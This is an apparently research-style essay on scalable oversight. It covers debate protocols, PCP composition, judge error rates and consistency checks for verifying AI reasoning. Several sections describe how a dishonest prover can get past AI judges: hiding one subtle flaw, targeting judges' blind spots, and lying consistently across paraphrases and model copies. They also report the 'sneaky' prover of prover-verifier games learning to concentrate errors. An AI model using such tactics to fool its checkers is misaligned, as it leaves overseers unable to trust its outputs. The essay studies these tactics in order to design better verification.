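There may be a way round the problem for mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims fall into two classes: those that depend precisely on every sub-claim, like proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, like much of empirical science. Debaters could then supply machine-checked proofs in Lean for the first class and debate only the second. This makes sense for proofs because their steps are precise and a program can check all of them without human attention.

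But "no clause of this contract is harmful" belongs to neither class, because a lawyer has to judge each clause and one harmful clause makes the claim false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses laws and contracts as its main example because small details in them matter, and it cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

The social science project contains a claim of this kind too. One of the unwritten requirements that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lists is that the agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyse whichever looks most surprising. Doing this once can make the main result worthless, even if the agent did everything else properly. The project can therefore include a claim about the literature that tolerates errors and a claim about the agent's own conduct that doesn't.

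Alice could make the contract claim less sensitive by weakening it to say that at least 990 of the 1,000 clauses are harmless. If she still labels each clause harmless, the weaker claim is false only when at least 11 of those labels are wrong. ρ falls from 1,000 to about 91, and 271 random checks are enough for 95% confidence. But the contract might still contain ten harmful clauses, and the client wanted to know that it contained none.

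Alice can't use the weaker claim as evidence for the stronger one, because the aggregator may accept a split only if correct answers to the sub-claims guarantee the correct conclusion. The paper assumes that people can easily verify this guarantee, which is a strong assumption even in the example about published papers. If journals rarely publish negative results, 66 sound papers might support a false assumption. All of Alice's sub-answers would then be correct, so Bob would have no error to find.

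The limit also rules out close verdicts. With 99 papers and a limit of 4, Alice can defend the claim that a majority supports the assumption only if at least 66 papers do, and the claim that there is no majority only if at most 33 do. If the number is between 34 and 65, she loses whichever answer she gives. When she loses because her argument is too sensitive, the auditor should treat the question as unsettled rather than conclude that the opposite is true.

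A higher limit would let more true arguments through. Since ρ is never more than the number of sub-claims, a limit of *q* would let through every valid argument, including conjunctive ones. In the worst case, Bob's random choices would then be no better than picking a leaf at random. For a conjunctive tree with 970,299 leaves, catching one false leaf with probability 95% would take about 2.9 million runs, because separate runs often reach the same leaf, and reading the whole tree once would be less work.

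## Can the check itself be delegated, or survive a judge who errs?

Every protocol so far has relied on a judge who reads a single step and correctly decides whether it is right. But a step, such as a clause that refers to three annexes, can be too long to read, and both people and language models make mistakes when checking steps.

One way to handle a long step is to have another evaluator read it and then spot-check that evaluator's work. Complexity theorists use a similar technique, called proof composition, to prove the PCP theorem. The idea goes back to Arora and Safra. *Lecture 5*, by Harsha and Fefferman, describes it as a necessary ingredient of all PCP constructions existing at the time, though Amireddy and colleagues have since managed without nesting one proof inside another.

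### Outer and inner verifiers

Suppose a verifier has tossed its coins and has to read 1,000 bits of the proof and apply a written rule to them. To read less, this outer verifier passes the rule to an inner verifier. For each possible outcome of the coin tosses, the prover has written an extra proof that the 1,000 bits chosen by that outcome satisfy the rule. The inner verifier reads a few places in the relevant extra proof and a few of the 1,000 bits. If the prover has already committed to the main proof, it only needs to write the extra proof for the outcome that occurs.

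An inner verifier that read only the extra proof would be easy to fool. Dinur and Reingold (2006), in *Assignment Testers*, call this a consistency flaw. If four regions on a map all border each other, three colours are not enough for the whole map, but any two regions can have different colours. A prover could therefore write six valid proofs, each showing that one pair can be coloured correctly. The inner verifier has to check the colours the prover wrote in the main table, not just whether suitable colours exist.

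Human reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose a contract never defines "delivery". Section 3 is fair only if the word means dispatch, and section 7 only if it means arrival. Two reviewers could each report that their section is fair on a reasonable reading, although no single reading makes both fair.

Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding*, and Dinur and Reingold independently defined the kind of inner verifier that composition needs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues call it a PCP of proximity, and Dinur and Reingold call it an assignment tester. An ordinary PCP verifier checks that a claim is true. A verifier for a PCP of proximity checks that a particular text satisfies a rule, and it reads only a few places in that text. It must meet two conditions:

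- **Completeness.** If the text satisfies the rule, the prover can write a proof that the verifier always accepts.
- **Soundness.** If more than a share δ of the text would have to change before it satisfied the rule, the verifier rejects with at least some fixed probability, whatever the prover writes.

There is no guarantee for a text that breaks the rule but comes within δ of satisfying it. A verifier that reads very little can't avoid this gap, because it will usually miss a single wrong bit.

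Ben-Sasson and colleagues give an example about graphs that also works with people. A table records which of 1,000 people are rivals, and the prover claims that they can form two teams with no rivals on the same team. The proof is a list of who goes on which team. The verifier picks a random entry in the table, looks up the two people's teams, and rejects if they are rivals on the same team. If more than 5% of the table would have to change to make the claim true, then any list of teams fails at more than 5% of the entries, and 59 checks will find a failure with probability above 95%. If the claim is false only because of one pair of rivals, the prover can offer a list that fails only at that pair, and the verifier will almost certainly miss it.

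PCPs of proximity tend to be harder to build than ordinary PCPs. *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (2025) reports that no general method is known for converting an ordinary PCP into a PCP of proximity without looking at how the ordinary PCP works.

### How far from acceptable?

Since the inner verifier can overlook small violations, the outer verifier must make sure that a false claim produces large ones. Ordinary soundness guarantees only that the 1,000 bits will often break the rule, and changing a single bit might be enough to repair them.

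Composition needs the stronger property of robust soundness, which means that when a claim is false, the bits the outer verifier would read are on average far from any it would accept. Bafna and colleagues use this form. Ben-Sasson and colleagues mostly use a closely related form, in which, with at least a fixed probability, more than a certain share of those bits would have to change for the verifier to accept. Robust soundness is different from ε-robustness, which means that a few wrong answers leave an evaluation's conclusion unchanged.

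Composition works if this outer distance is at least as large as the inner verifier's δ. Suppose that more than 100 of the 1,000 bits (10%) would have to change to satisfy the rule, and that the inner verifier can overlook violations of up to 50 bits (5%). The distance is then large enough. But if changing one bit would satisfy the rule, the inner verifier may accept a false claim every time.

When the condition holds, the two verifiers' chances of detecting a false claim multiply. If the outer verifier picks a sufficiently bad set of bits with probability 1/2, and the inner verifier then rejects with probability 1/2, together they reject the false claim with probability at least 1/4. The number of bits read depends only on the inner verifier.

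Dinur and Reingold get the required distance by encoding the entries. Suppose the outer verifier reads two long entries and rejects them. To make them acceptable, the prover would have to replace at least one entry with a different one. If any two codewords differ in at least 20% of their places, this means changing at least 10% of that entry's bits, even if the prover starts from a damaged codeword halfway between two codewords. That is at least 5% of all the bits read, however long the entries are.

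Composition can also be repeated. In one of Dinur and Reingold's constructions, each round reduces a check on *n* bits to a check on about *n*⁰·⁹⁹ bits. Ignoring constant factors, a million bits would become about 870,000 after one round and about 160 after 100 rounds. But if each round missed 1% of false claims, 100 rounds would miss about 63%. Dinur and Reingold therefore need steps between rounds that restore the checks' reliability.

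### What a hierarchy of evaluators would need

The same condition applies when people or AI models check one another's work. In the earlier example of a design document, a page passes if at least 90 of its 100 answers are favourable. Suppose an AI evaluator reports that a page passes, and a person checks five of its answers at random. If only 30 answers should be favourable, the evaluator must have falsified 60, and the person has a 99% chance of finding a false one. If 85 should be favourable, the evaluator needs only five false answers, and the person's chance of finding one is 23%.

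An evaluator's yes or no has no parts to sample, so the person can check it only by judging the whole step again. Suppose the evaluator approves a 1,000-word step that is wrong because one sentence is missing the word "not". Somebody who reads a few random sentences of the step will probably miss the error.

Checking a verdict can be delegated only if the evaluator records separate grounds for it, many of which would be false if the verdict were false. The checkers must also all use the same fixed text, or they may repeat the mistake about the word "delivery".

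Even then, the composition theorem doesn't cover human judgement, because a PCP of proximity needs a written rule. The auditor can still sample the recorded grounds, but each added level makes the check less reliable. If every level catches 90% of the errors that reach it, three levels together catch 73% and ten catch 35%.

### Honest transcripts with harmless faults

The standard PCP verifier never rejects an honest proof in the PCP format, because such a proof contains no mistakes and the verifier applies its rule perfectly. Ordinary arguments can contain mistakes even when they reach the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of the 154 solutions with correct final answers contained a false step. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore had to read past minor defects to the first fatal error in a proof.

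Judges also make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. If the judge checks 60 steps of a flawless transcript, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. An auditor who rejects every transcript with a flag will therefore reject most of the flawless ones.

The auditor could count the flags instead. Suppose that 5% of the steps in a bad transcript are wrong and the judge catches 90% of the wrong steps it checks. On average, three of the 60 steps are wrong and lead to 2.7 flags, and the other 57 lead to 1.1 false alarms. The bad transcript therefore averages about 3.8 flags, compared with 1.2 for the honest one.

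But with only 60 checks, the two counts overlap a lot. If the auditor rejects any transcript with three or more flags, about 12% of honest transcripts fail and 25% of bad ones pass. To bring both figures below 5%, the auditor needs about 225 checks and should accept transcripts with up to eight flags. If the judge never made mistakes, 59 checks would be enough.

The limit of eight flags also depends on knowing how often the judge raises false alarms. If the true rate is 3% instead of 2%, nearly a quarter of honest transcripts will fail.

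Counting flags is useless if a single wrong step matters. Suppose the judge checks every step in a transcript of 1,000. The average number of flags is 20 if all the steps are correct and 20.9 if one is wrong, but the count typically varies by four or five through chance alone. To find the wrong step, someone has to recheck every flagged step, and there is still a 10% chance that the judge never flagged the wrong one.

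### Telling a few faults from many

Property testing is the study of algorithms that read a small part of an object to decide whether it has some property. A standard tester must accept objects that have the property and reject those that are far from having it. *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) introduced testers that must also accept objects that nearly have the property. A tolerant tester might accept a transcript if at most 1% of its steps are faulty and reject it if more than 5% are.

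A standard tester is already slightly tolerant if each place it reads is equally likely to be anywhere in the object. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, explains that if such a tester reads *q* places, it can tolerate faults in around 1/*q* of the places in the object, so reading more places makes it less tolerant. For example, if one place in 600 is faulty, a tester that reads 60 places will miss all the faults about 90% of the time.

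Ron also shows that tolerant testing is essentially the same task as estimating how far an object is from having the property. An auditor with a tolerant tester can test whether the distance is nearer to 1/3 or 2/3, discard a third of the range, and repeat on what remains. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 2 percentage points.

An auditor who estimates the share of checks that fail can greatly overestimate how much is wrong, as an example from Ron shows. One way to test whether a list is in order is to pick an entry and search for it by looking at the middle of the list, moving to the half where the entry should be, and repeating. In the list 1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7, only the 8 is out of place. But a search for 4, 5, 6 or 7 reaches the 8 first, moves left and never finds the number. Half the searches fail because of one fault, and the same can happen in a list of a million entries.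 In a transcript, a mistake in one definition could likewise cause half the steps to fail a check.

For some properties, a tolerant tester must also read far more bits than a standard one. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) describes a file that contains many copies of a string, followed by much shorter PCPs of proximity about that string. A standard tester can use these proofs to check the string while reading a fixed number of bits. A tolerant tester can't rely on them, because they take up so little of the file that damage within the allowed limit could destroy them completely. It has to test the string without them, and the number of bits it must read grows as a power of the file's length.

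An auditor who wants to forgive minor faults should therefore find out which parts of a transcript the checks depend on. If every check uses a one-page table of definitions, it is safer to check that page in full and allow no faults there.

### Independent mistakes and shared blind spots

Majority voting reduces independent mistakes here too. With three judges for each step, false alarms fall from 2% to about 0.12%, and the share of wrong steps missed falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the judges check 60 steps, they flag at least one in about 7% of honest transcripts and 95% of bad ones. This takes 180 judgements, fewer than the 225 a single judge needed.

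Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges share. If they all accept a certain kind of persuasive but invalid argument, and the prover uses it for every wrong step, the judges catch none of them. A bad transcript then gets an average of 1.1 flags in 60 checks, slightly fewer than an honest one.

The 90% catch rate in the example is an average over many kinds of error. A dishonest prover can choose the kinds that the judge is worst at noticing, so the catch rate for those errors is the one that matters.

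### Measured error rates

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models check single steps of mathematical proofs. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and mathematical experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. The marking took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step.

The table applies four of the measured error rates to the flag-counting audit. The first row shows the judge from the example. The last column gives the approximate number of checks needed to reject less than 5% of honest transcripts and accept less than 5% of bad ones. It assumes that 5% of the steps in a bad transcript are wrong and that the judge's mistakes on different steps are independent.

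| Judge | Correct steps flagged | Wrong steps caught | Average flags in 60 checks (honest) | Average flags in 60 checks (bad) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 2% | 90% | 1.2 | 3.8 | 225 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 78.7% | 3.4 | 5.6 | 550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 78.6% | 7.1 | 9.1 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 43.7% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 850 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 14.1% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5,700 |

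GPT-4.1 raises the fewest false alarms because it accepts nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues also found that the weaker judges they tested marked almost every step as correct. All four models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

The experts also marked a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step's own reasoning was sound. This is partly why 42% of the steps counted as wrong. The level-by-level measure that Chen and colleagues use for ε-robustness would count the original mistake only once, so an auditor can't compare the experts' share of wrong steps with a limit based on that measure.

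Pandit and colleagues also tested majority votes over 4 to 16 quick judgements by a small open model, gpt-oss-20B. Voting barely changed the model's score, but letting it reason for longer raised a combined measure of the two accuracy rates from about 60 to 71 out of 100. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so more time on each step helps more than several rushed judgements. The model probably makes many of the same mistakes each time, because if its mistakes had been independent, voting should have moved the score noticeably up or down.

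Some of these mistakes follow a recognisable pattern. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, tended to accept claims that the solution had only partly justified. In one case, it marked a step as correct even though the solution stated a general result and proved it only for a single input.

A judge may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model it is checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so the gap may partly reflect how subtle they were. The models that wrote the solutions had not been told to deceive the judge, and a prover that searched for the judge's weaknesses could probably get more errors past it.

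### Noticing an error and finding it

Judges are better at detecting that a solution contains an error than at locating it. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 94% of the flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify*, but when asked to name the first wrong step, it was right for only 63%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes between two failures, accepting every step of a flawed solution and rejecting the solution but blaming the wrong step.

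Independent sets of labels show the same difference. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both sets had a first wrong step marked, the steps matched only 51% of the time, although chance would have given 15%. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judge and human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a solution met a given criterion and 81% of the time on which step was relevant.

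An auditor who only has to accept or reject a transcript can use a judge who notices errors but can't locate them. But the opponent in a doubly-efficient debate has to name the wrong step, so the lower figures apply there.

Human experts also disagree about how serious an error is. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions and had two experts grade each of the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. The two grades matched for 58% of the proofs and were within one point for 85%. The paper cites about 90% agreement for competitions that mark each solution simply as right or wrong.

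Agreement between judges varies with the task. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people looked for errors in reasoning about puzzles, and any two of them agreed 89% to 93% of the time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two raters agreed about 80% of the time or slightly more on whether an AI agent had completed a web task, but only 73% of the time on whether it had gone about it properly. Four annotators for *ARBOR* (2026) reached a decision on 176 steps that a program had flagged as faulty. They confirmed 110 and judged the rest, more than a third, to be false alarms.

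High agreement between judges can mean very little when nearly all steps are correct. If two judges each flag 2% of steps at random, they will agree on about 96% of steps. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a required step was present in a piece of legal reasoning, but a measure that corrects for chance gave only 0.14, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was low because almost every step was present, so it doesn't show that the annotators were careless. But for the same reason, the 97% is little evidence of how well they would notice a missing step.

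False-alarm rates have a similar problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a checker on research papers whose authors have disclosed errors, and counts any flag that doesn't match a disclosed error as a false alarm. Some of those flags may point to real errors that nobody had reported, so the measured rate is an upper limit on the true one.

An auditor can estimate how often a judge catches errors by planting some in correct transcripts, as Ospanov and colleagues did with proofs. Pandit and colleagues chose not to plant errors because artificial ones may not resemble those that models make naturally. A dishonest prover's errors may resemble neither kind, so a high score on planted errors gives only limited assurance that the judge would catch the prover's.

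## Can reasoning in ordinary language be written so that errors spread?

If a false step also caused conflicts elsewhere in the text, a judge who overlooked it would have more chances to catch the error. Some ordinary records have this redundancy. Suppose a company lists what each of its 100 departments spent in each of 100 weeks, with a total for each department and each week, and a grand total that should equal the sum of either set of totals. If somebody falsifies one entry, two of the table's 202 sums no longer add up.

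An auditor who checks one sum at random must add up 100 numbers and has about a 1% chance of finding a problem. A cheat can remove even this risk by changing the department's total, the week's total and the grand total to match. All 202 sums are then correct, though only four of the table's 10,201 numbers have changed. By contrast, two different Hadamard codewords differ in half their places.

For any method of adding redundancy to prose, an auditor should ask whether one false claim causes many conflicts, whether someone who reads only a little of the text can see them, and whether a careful liar can avoid them by staying consistent.

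### Asking related questions

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through its group. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such conflicts to find mistakes in answers that nobody can verify directly.

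Even Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do, sometimes gives conflicting scores to equivalent positions. It scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions, the program's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. A search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

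Language models did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80% in 10.9% of 175 pairs. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten logical rules and scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A pair of forecasts failed the negation check if it was at least about as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on more than half of the pairs.

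More recent models are more consistent, but not reliably so. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked each of 350 logic questions in five versions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Putting a question into the passive voice made almost no difference. The model had more trouble with contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The older o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions.

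Gu and Chen's measure requires every answer to be correct, so it needs an answer key. An auditor of a hard evaluation doesn't have one and can only compare the answers with each other. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) did this for 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. They asked for the probability that a label applies and, separately, for the probability that it doesn't. Over 480 such pairs, the sum of the two answers from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 percentage points. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the average difference was 12.2 points when the model wrote its probabilities as text and 29.3 when Li and colleagues read them from its next-word probabilities.

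A perfect score on this test would mean very little, because a model could get one without reading the texts. It would never contradict itself if it always gave 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X". Similarly, Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several newspapers that may be careful or careless. The right probability that one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful is 25.8%. The plant will close with probability 11.4% if the *Gazette* is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

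0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate conversations. The two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave overall probabilities that were on average within 2 percentage points of what their other answers implied.

A model could still pass while misleading people into believing that the plant will probably close. If it put the overall probability at 60% and raised the 37.4% to 76.9%, the equation would hold exactly. Two of the four numbers would be false, but an auditor who knew only the equation would have no reason to suspect either.

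An auditor can still learn something about honest mistakes from consistency. Within each of the seven models, larger violations went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Potash points out that this is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The relationship varied with model size in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, a 2025 study. Larger models that answered paraphrased questions consistently tended to be more accurate, but among smaller models the more consistent ones were less accurate.

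The signal probably gets weaker once developers train models to be consistent. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) describes a training method that cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's inconsistency across logically equivalent questions from above 30% to about 15%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts so that they violated a chosen rule less often, but the forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious conflicts between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but those between its answers to paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

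### Why a consistent set of false answers passes

The linearity test also passes a codeword that encodes false data. A PCP verifier detects the false data afterwards, because the code makes half of the combined checks fail if even one equation is violated. Negations and paraphrases don't spread an error in this way.

Suppose a model answers five versions of the same question about each of 1,000 contract clauses. If it lies about clause 417 in only one version, its answers conflict in four of the 10,000 possible comparisons between versions of the same question. If it tells the same lie in all five, none of its answers conflict, and a random check is no more likely to find the lie than if the model had answered only one version.

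Questioning separate copies of the model doesn't prevent this. The copies don't need to see one another's answers if they all follow the same simple rule, such as treating clause 417 as fair whenever it comes up.

Models also make consistent mistakes unintentionally, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave pairs of models claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and their opposites. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself, but one that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is as consistent as a model that is right, so checking for contradictions won't reveal its error.

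After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the cases where both models in a pair accepted a false claim, depending on the dataset. They also prove that it's impossible to tell from the answers alone how often both models make the same consistent mistake, because the same answers would have been correct if the other of the two paired claims had been true.

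### Working out the answer again

A second model, or a fresh copy of the first, can repeat the evaluation without seeing the original. This works well in the prime-counting tree. If the first tree wrongly marks 9,991 as prime and the second gets every leaf right, the totals are 1,230 and 1,229, and the auditor can detect the error by comparing them. If both trees split the range in the same way, the auditor can find 9,991 with about 14 more comparisons.

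Here a single false leaf is certain to cause a visible conflict, which no random check within one tree can guarantee. But the auditor must run a second full evaluation, and the second tree must not contain the same mistake. For example, two models that judge by appearance would probably both call 9,991 prime, because its smallest prime factor is 97.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they both accept the same false claim with probability

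*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each have an error rate of *p* = 10% and their errors are independent, the probability that both err is 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, it is 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

Those two correlations come from their experiments, which used a simple classifier to read each model's judgements from its internal activations. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Choosing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An auditor therefore gains more from choosing a more accurate second model than from choosing one from a different family.

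*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design (two copies of one model share both).

Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula gives the same figure:

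10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

With 100 such judges the result is only 4.6, and it can never exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

In a test on Colombian law reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right for 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right for 90.5%.

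The vote discarded information that an auditor could have used. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, but the majority was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of the majority's errors at least one model disagreed and was right. An auditor who investigated every disagreement would have found most of these errors, but would also have investigated many correct answers.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results for agreement between models. One strong model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the method used agreement with other models to choose among them. On the benchmark where this helped most, it chose a correct solution for 56.7% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for choosing the strong model's most frequent answer and 30.0% for asking a single model to check the solutions. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different mistakes.

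The kind of question probably matters too. Answers to AIME, a mathematics competition the paper uses as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely reach the same wrong number. If the question is whether a clause is fair, there is only one wrong answer, so any two models that are wrong will agree.

Using a different decomposition may avoid some shared mistakes, but when two derivations disagree, the auditor knows that at least one is wrong and still has to find out which. Potash compared each model's direct estimate of a probability with the estimate implied by its answers to the parts. The implied estimate was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases.

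### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to train models to write so that errors are easier to notice. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a much larger prover. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

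The method made correct solutions easier for people to check. Over several rounds of the game, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover rewarded only for right answers. They call this loss the legibility tax.

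The sneaky prover learned to concentrate its errors. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to contain a single subtle flaw among sound steps. When GPT-4 graded small portions of these solutions, the grade of the worst portion stayed low but the average grade rose. This makes spot-checking harder because fewer sentences are false.

The game rewards this behaviour because the verifier reads the whole solution, and a solution with one small flaw is more convincing than one with five. But the helpful prover gets no reward for using a format in which checking a few random sentences would reveal an error.

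The verifier's soundness is also uncertain. It is a trained model, unlike the fixed algorithm that checks self-proving models, so Kirchner and colleagues could only test it by attacking it. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack for 8,000 training steps, but smaller verifiers stayed vulnerable for longer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete.

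Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed most of the loss in accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They trained the first, the solver, only to get right answers. They then trained the second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though they suggest that this was partly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof.

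A faithful translator also preserves the solver's wrong answers, so a clear and convincing translation could make a mistake harder to notice. Kim and Lee therefore penalise the translator during training for making wrong answers look convincing. They can do this only because they know the right answers to the training problems.

Kim and Lee prove that at an equilibrium of their game, where neither player gains by changing its strategy, the translator keeps every answer and the verifier accepts exactly the correct ones. The theorem doesn't ensure that training reaches an equilibrium, and it allows a false solution to differ from an acceptable one in only one place. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

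### Translating the reasoning into Lean

Writing the reasoning in a formal language removes the need to spread errors, because a program can check every step. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, rejects a proof if even one step out of 10,000 is invalid, so the auditor has no reason to sample.

The auditor still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a customer's balance can never be negative. They define the balance as deposits minus withdrawals and use Lean's natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction has to produce another natural number, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Lean will accept a proof that the balance is never negative, and every step of it will be valid, but the theorem doesn't rule out a customer withdrawing more than they deposited.

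For a complete formal proof, a person has to read only the final statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which Lean can list. The steps in between can't make a false statement provable, whatever their author meant by them. The statement and definitions for a 10,000-step proof may fit on one page, which an auditor can read in full.

Formalisation gives less assurance when the final product is prose. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that pairs each step of a written mathematical proof with a formal step. Lean checks the formal step, and its result is used to label the written step. The system has labelled 10,634 proofs to train models that check proofs written in ordinary language.

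Each label is right only if the formal step means the same as the written step. A written proof with 10,000 steps could be mistranslated at any of them, and a random sample will probably miss a single mismatch. The two versions can differ even in careful human work, as the constants did in the proof for doubly-efficient debate.

Many of the claims in an evaluation can't be translated into Lean. Lean could prove that a contract's payment dates never conflict, but nobody can give it a definition of fairness that a lawyer would accept for every clause. Somebody could instead add 1,000 assumptions, each stating that one clause is fair, and Lean would correctly derive that the whole contract is fair. But if one assumption is false, the auditor still has to find it among the 1,000.

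A model can still formalise part of its reasoning. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that extracts equations from a model's reasoning as the model writes and checks them on an ordinary processor. The paper compares this to "design for testability" in chip-making, where engineers add structures to a chip just to make defects easy to detect. It suggests training models to state more intermediate claims that a program can check with little compute, even when the final answer doesn't need them. The claims left in prose would be no easier to check, but people would have more time to read them.

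### The missing distance guarantee

No known method of rewriting prose has a proved distance guarantee. Under such a guarantee, if the conclusion were false, a large share of the rewritten text would have to differ from any text that would pass the checks, however the prover wrote it.

Some recent work offers other kinds of guarantees. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) scores each step using only premises that have already passed a check, so that an early mistake doesn't distort the judgement of later steps, and gives statistical guarantees for these scores. The method helps detect errors caused by earlier ones, but it evaluates every step and doesn't make a false step easier to find by sampling. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a claim is accepted after passing a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting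 a false claim through. That limit depends on how well people carry out the checks, whereas the distance of an error-correcting code is guaranteed by its construction.

English can express a code that spreads errors. An auditor could choose many random selections of clauses from the contract and ask the model whether each contains an odd number of unfair clauses. The answers would form a Hadamard codeword, and a lie about clause 417 would make half of them false. The difficulty is that each selection would contain about 500 clauses, and the lawyer would have to judge all of them to check one answer.

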